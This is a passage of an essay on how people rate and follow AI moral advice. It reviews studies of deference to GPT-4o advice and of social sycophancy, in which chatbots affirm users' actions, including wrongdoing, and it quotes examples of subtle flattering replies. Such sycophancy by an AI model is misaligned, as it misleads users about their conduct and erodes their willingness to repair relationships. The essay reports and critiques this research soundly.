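On Nichols's version of sentimentalism, a model could also give verdicts in familiar cases by applying rules that people have already formed. Even if the arguments are right, it could still tell Nora what it costs to leave a lease, or point out that Jess is about to sign one. Nora can check the cost herself, and she has the feelings and experience to judge why it matters that Jess is about to sign.

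The arguments would also exclude some human advisers. If only people who have been betrayed can judge how much it hurts, Nora shouldn't ask an aunt who has never been betrayed. Most people would still think the aunt worth asking, provided she had listened carefully to friends who had been. A chatbot can draw on many more such stories, but it should present them as other people's.

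## How users judge and follow moral advice from AI

Nora will probably decide within a minute or two of reading the chatbot's reply whether it is good, and then whether to follow it. Studies of both decisions have found that people tend to rate moral advice from language models highly, and that it influences them even when they say they don't much trust its source. People also prefer advice that takes their side, so their approval is a poor guide to its quality.

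### Rated above a professional ethicist

In 2024, Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. A person had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other, but the raters didn't know this. They rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the author seemed. When they learned that a computer had written one passage in each pair, they correctly guessed which one more often than chance would predict. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and the passages didn't advise anyone.

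In 2025, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to moral questions from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column, with those of its columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. In 2023, Howe and colleagues had found that people preferred ChatGPT's advice to that of professional advice columnists.

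None of this shows that the models' advice was better. In the word-game experiments, people mistook a greater amount of advice for better advice, and a chatbot can easily write more than a columnist has room for. Style could have a similar effect. A columnist writes partly to interest thousands of readers who don't have the problem, while a chatbot writes as if to one person and usually sounds patient. To rule out these explanations, researchers could edit both sets of answers to the same length and tone before anyone rated them. They could also remove the best argument from some answers without changing the style, and see whether the ratings fell.

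Readers may also rate advice highly simply because they like its conclusion. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in Britain six everyday dilemmas. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and then find that you could get $300 for it online. GPT-4o had written four sentences of advice for each side of each dilemma. People who read the altruistic advice, such as keeping the promise, rated its quality 79 out of 100 on average, while those who read the selfish advice rated it 39.

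The same model wrote both kinds of advice to the same length, so the 40-point gap must come mostly from what the advice recommended and the reasons it gave. Perhaps the selfish advice was worse. But if readers mark advice down because they dislike its conclusion, a model could beat a columnist merely by recommending what most people already think, even though a good ethicist sometimes has to tell readers something they don't want to hear.

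### Following an adviser they trust less

In the abstract, people are wary of moral advice from machines. Landes and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Myers and Everett in which people rated human moral advisers as more trustworthy than AI advisers that gave identical advice. In their own experiment, Landes and colleagues tested whether this wariness offers any protection. GPT-4o wrote all the advice. The researchers told half the participants that it came from ChatGPT and the other half that it came from Frederick Shields, a fictional adviser with a PhD in philosophy.

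People rated Shields as more reliable, by 58 points to 51, and trusted him more when the advice was altruistic. After each piece of advice, they marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. Those who had read selfish advice answered about 13 points nearer the selfish end, but this gap did not differ significantly between the two advisers. If Nora says she would never take moral advice from a chatbot, that is weak evidence that its reply won't influence her.

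People's stated distrust of moral advice from AI may not last. *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes a Wharton business school study in which most people preferred not to take ethical advice from a computer, but felt more positively about it after seeing how good the advice could be. This change is reasonable if they were impressed by good judgement, but the advice's length, patient tone or welcome conclusion would not have given them better grounds for trust.

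### Potted plants and sentient laptops

Someone who defers sensibly pays attention to an adviser's record. To test whether people do this with a model, Landes and colleagues ran a second experiment with 490 people. Participants first answered one of two dilemmas, then asked "AdviceAI" their own questions. AdviceAI was really GPT-4o, instructed to give either very useful advice or advice that only looked useful. For someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of a project, the useless advice was to try daily interpretive dance and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. Finally, both groups read sensible advice from AdviceAI on the original dilemma, taken from the first experiment, and answered the dilemma again.

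People had noticed the difference. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33. Yet the useless version changed their minds at least as much. The average changes, which follow from the study's statistical model, were:

| AdviceAI's earlier advice | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish |
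| Useless | 11 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish |

The differences between the two rows are not statistically significant. This may be because people thought about the reasons in the final advice, in which case they were right to ignore who gave the advice, as Sonja was right to check her statistics after hearing Rahij's joke. Or they may have accepted the recommendation because it looked sensible enough.

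A third experiment, with 663 people, tested these explanations against each other. This time AdviceAI's earlier advice was always useful and its final recommendation always selfish, but the justification varied. One group read the original reasons. A second read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length equal. The reasons given to the third group were that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

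The absurd reasons backfired, making people about 7 points more altruistic. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this, so they treat it cautiously. The recommendation without reasons made people about 7 points more selfish. The average change across the group that read no reasons and the group that read good ones was 8.4 points, which implies roughly 10 points with good reasons. The difference between these two groups was not significant. A 2026 study by Krügel and colleagues also found that justifying ChatGPT's advice on a sacrificial dilemma didn't make it more persuasive.

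Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to one piece of advice at a time. They check that it "seems good enough", and if nothing looks wrong, they move towards what it recommends. But people tended to say that their answer would have been the same regardless, and those who had read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them reconsider.

The conclusion is plausible, but the third experiment supports it less firmly than it might seem. Landes and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or eight or nine points, so they could easily have missed a real difference of three. The restated dilemma also reminded people that the laptop would fetch $300. Hardly anyone needs an adviser to explain why that is a reason to sell it online, so an adviser's good reasons could add little. They might matter much more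 to someone like Nora, who may not have thought about the lease until somebody mentioned it.

The result is still discouraging for people who think advice should improve the user's understanding. A model can supply excellent reasons, but users who check them only for absurdity won't understand the problem any better. An adviser with poor judgement could also pass that check on most questions, because language models rarely write anything that looks absurd.

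### How often models take the user's side

Sycophancy is harder to spot than an absurd reason. Researchers used to measure it by checking whether a model agreed with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues study what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026). A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by replying "You did what was right for you" if Nora wrote that she felt she had done wrong by keeping quiet.

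They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen on three sets of messages. For the first and third sets, GPT-4o sorted the replies into those that openly affirmed what the user had done or planned, those that openly disapproved, and the rest. The affirmation rate is then:

rate = affirming replies ÷ (affirming replies + disapproving replies)

For the second set, the models simply had to say whether the user was in the wrong.

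| Messages | Example | People who affirmed | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | Whether to tell an ex that you still love her | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong | Leaving bags of rubbish in a park that has no bins | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about questionable acts | Copying a supervisor's signature onto some work | Not measured | 47% |

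Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did. For requests for advice, the gap was 48 percentage points, and the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

The figure in the second row is zero because the researchers picked only posts whose writers the Reddit community had condemned. Any adviser who ever disagreed with that community would score above zero. The row also can't distinguish flattery from leniency, since a model that went easy on everybody would excuse these writers too. A better test would give the model the same quarrel twice, once from each side. Suppose Nora kept something from Jess, who later found out. A lenient adviser would tell both of them that Nora's silence was understandable. A sycophantic one would tell Nora that she had been tactful and Jess that she had been betrayed.

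The rates also leave out most of the replies, because most took no open stance on the user's actions. In an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), this was true of 57 to 86 per cent of replies to requests for advice, depending on the model, and of 68 per cent of the human replies. As a share of all replies, people openly affirmed the user 12 per cent of the time. Two of the smaller models did so about as often, and the other nine models did so more often. The general finding therefore holds, but the size of the gap between models and people depends heavily on how researchers count the replies.

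Anthropic's 2025 study *Values in the Wild* analysed about 308,000 real conversations from one week in which Claude's replies involved a value judgement. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28 per cent of them, reframed those values in 7 per cent and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent. It also tended to echo users' values, for example by stressing authenticity to someone who had mentioned it. Anthropic acknowledged that this can be appropriate or sycophantic, and that its figures don't show which. Nora values honesty and friendship, and a good adviser would support her in both, but it would be worrying if a reply supported whichever value she used to justify what she already wanted to do.

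### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from Reddit, such as one in which a man announces his wife's pregnancy at Christmas, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that told them they were either in the right or in the wrong.

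In the third experiment, people chose a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The conflict had to resemble one of four situations, including getting involved in someone else's business, as Nora might. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

People then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after an agreeable reply than after a disapproving one.

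| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

A warm, chatty tone had no significant effect on these judgements, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. People trusted the reply more when told a human had written it, as in the experiment with Frederick Shields, but it influenced them just as much when they were told an AI had. Many also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In these messages, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an agreeable one.

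The agreeable chatbot also mentioned the other person's point of view much less often, in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies. Cheng and colleagues think this may be part of the explanation. An adviser who talks only about how hard the situation is for Nora may say nothing false but still leave out Jess's point of view.

People rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than the disapproving ones. In the live chat, they were also 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the agreeable chatbot again for similar questions. They had more trust in its competence and integrity, too.

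Users didn't seem to notice the chatbot's flattery. In the earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that 7 per cent of those who had the agreeable chatbot described it, without prompting, as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent of those who had the disapproving one. One reason, Stanford University (2026) suggests, is that models rarely tell users outright that they are right. When a user asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to stem from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. This reads like analysis, and a user who checked it only for obvious nonsense would accept it.

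However, the disapproving chatbot in these experiments was not an honest adviser, because it had to find fault with everyone. The results therefore compare an adviser that always takes the user's side with one that never does, and they don't show how either compares with sound advice or with no advice. Some of the effect may come from the disapproving chatbot talking people into apologies they didn't owe, especially in the live chats, where the researchers had chosen ambiguous conflicts. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but found that people often took them as agreement. People's preference for the agreeable chatbot is also unsurprising, since the other one condemned them whatever they said. An adviser that sometimes disagreed, and explained why, might do better.

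The experiments show that an adviser's stance can make people view their own conduct more or less favourably, and that they trust the adviser more when the change is in their favour.

### Whether newer models flatter less

The counts for each model allow a limited comparison between GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and GPT-5, which followed in August 2025. The answer depends on the measure:

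| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice: affirming share of replies that took an open stance | 91% | 91% |
| Requests for advice: affirming share of all replies | 19% | 39% |
| Questionable acts: affirming share of replies that took an open stance | 67% | 57% |
| Questionable acts: affirming share of all replies | 15% | 4% |

GPT-5 endorsed far fewer questionable acts than GPT-4o. It also openly disapproved of fewer, 3 per cent compared with 7, because it took no stance in 92 per cent of its replies. On ordinary requests for advice, it openly affirmed users twice as often as GPT-4o did. Whether GPT-5 appears to be an improvement therefore depends on the measure, since a developer could cite the last row as progress and a critic could cite the second against it.

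A model is sometimes right to take no stance. If Nora asked only how to word a message to Jess, she might not want an opinion on whether to send it. But when someone mentions in passing that they plan to copy a signature, a reply that only helps with the rest of the message leaves the plan unchallenged. A measure that excludes such replies won't detect when a model has gone from praising bad ideas to helping with them without comment.

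Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about the chatbots people use in late 2026. But they show that a newer model isn't always less sycophantic, and that a single score can hide a change for the worse.

### Why approval cannot certify an adviser

Suppose, with invented figures, that users' first leanings on moral questions are right 60 per cent of the time. One chatbot always agrees with them, while another is right 80 per cent of the time, whatever the user thinks. Users approve of 90 per cent of the replies that agree with them and 50 per cent of those that don't.

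| Chatbot | Agrees with the user | Gives the right answer | Wins approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| Judges independently | 56% | 80% | 72% |

A developer who chose by user approval would pick the worse adviser. The figures exaggerate the preference that Cheng and colleagues found, but a smaller preference would produce the same ranking unless users also approved somewhat more of correct advice. They may well do so, for instance when a reply mentions something they had plainly overlooked. The studies so far don't show whether this effect outweighs the pleasure of being agreed with.

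This is a version of the credentials problem in which the person checking the advice has a stake in the answer. Nora's judgment of the chatbot's advice is least reliable when she most wants a particular reply. The raters in the study of The Ethicist were judging other people's problems, so flattery of the letter writer would have swayed them less. Their ratings can't show how the letter writers would have responded to being told they were wrong.

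Users' approval also affects how models behave, since developers often use it in post-training. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Peking University biologist Shaoshuai Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of such training (Meng, 2026). Cheng and colleagues add that developers have little commercial reason to correct it, because people return to a chatbot that agrees with them. If each new version learns from users' approval of the last one, a mild tendency to agree could grow.

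Users don't welcome every kind of flattery, though. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a public backlash against its excessive praise. Such backlash may stop developers from releasing models that openly flatter users, but it will do less to prevent a reply that describes Nora's silence as "a considered choice to respect their privacy", because she is unlikely to recognise that as flattery and complain.

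### Training and testing against other standards

Developers don't have to rely on users' approval. In the experiments, a few lines of instructions were enough to stop GPT-4o from endorsing people's actions. Models also differ widely without special instructions, which suggests that at least some are more sycophantic than the technology requires. In the 2025 version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues report that DeepSeek's model affirmed 71 per cent of the questionable acts on which it took a stance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 29 per cent and Qwen's model 22 per cent.

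It is easier to make a model disagree than to make it disagree only when the user is wrong. The instructed GPT-4o disagreed with everyone, which is as useless to Nora as constant agreement. To train or test a model to disagree at the right times, someone other than the user has to decide when the user is wrong. Cheng and colleagues used the votes of Reddit readers, who had no stake in the quarrels, and recommend that regulators require audits of this kind before a model's release.

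Meng asks how to interpret the comparison with people. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They chose strangers as the baseline because many people regard AI systems as neutral. The results held when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit readers. Nora's sister might side with her more often than a stranger would, out of loyalty, or less often, because she knows Nora's faults and will have to live with the consequences. Cheng and colleagues say this remains an open question.

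Some tests don't require researchers to choose a baseline, such as giving a model both sides of the same quarrel. Researchers can also add a sentence to Nora's message that reveals which answer she hopes for, and see whether the advice changes. Experts can write criteria that require a reply to consider Jess's point of view, which the agreeable chatbot in the live chats rarely did. Developers can also use any of these tests to train a model, provided they hold back other cases to check that it hasn't merely learned the test.

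People with different moral views could accept the test's results, since hardly anyone thinks Nora's obligations to Jess depend on which answer Nora would like. A model that passed could still be wrong about the lease, and users might find it less pleasant than its competitors. Nora can try a rough version of the test herself by describing the situation as though she were Jess, or a stranger with no view about Mark, and comparing the two replies.
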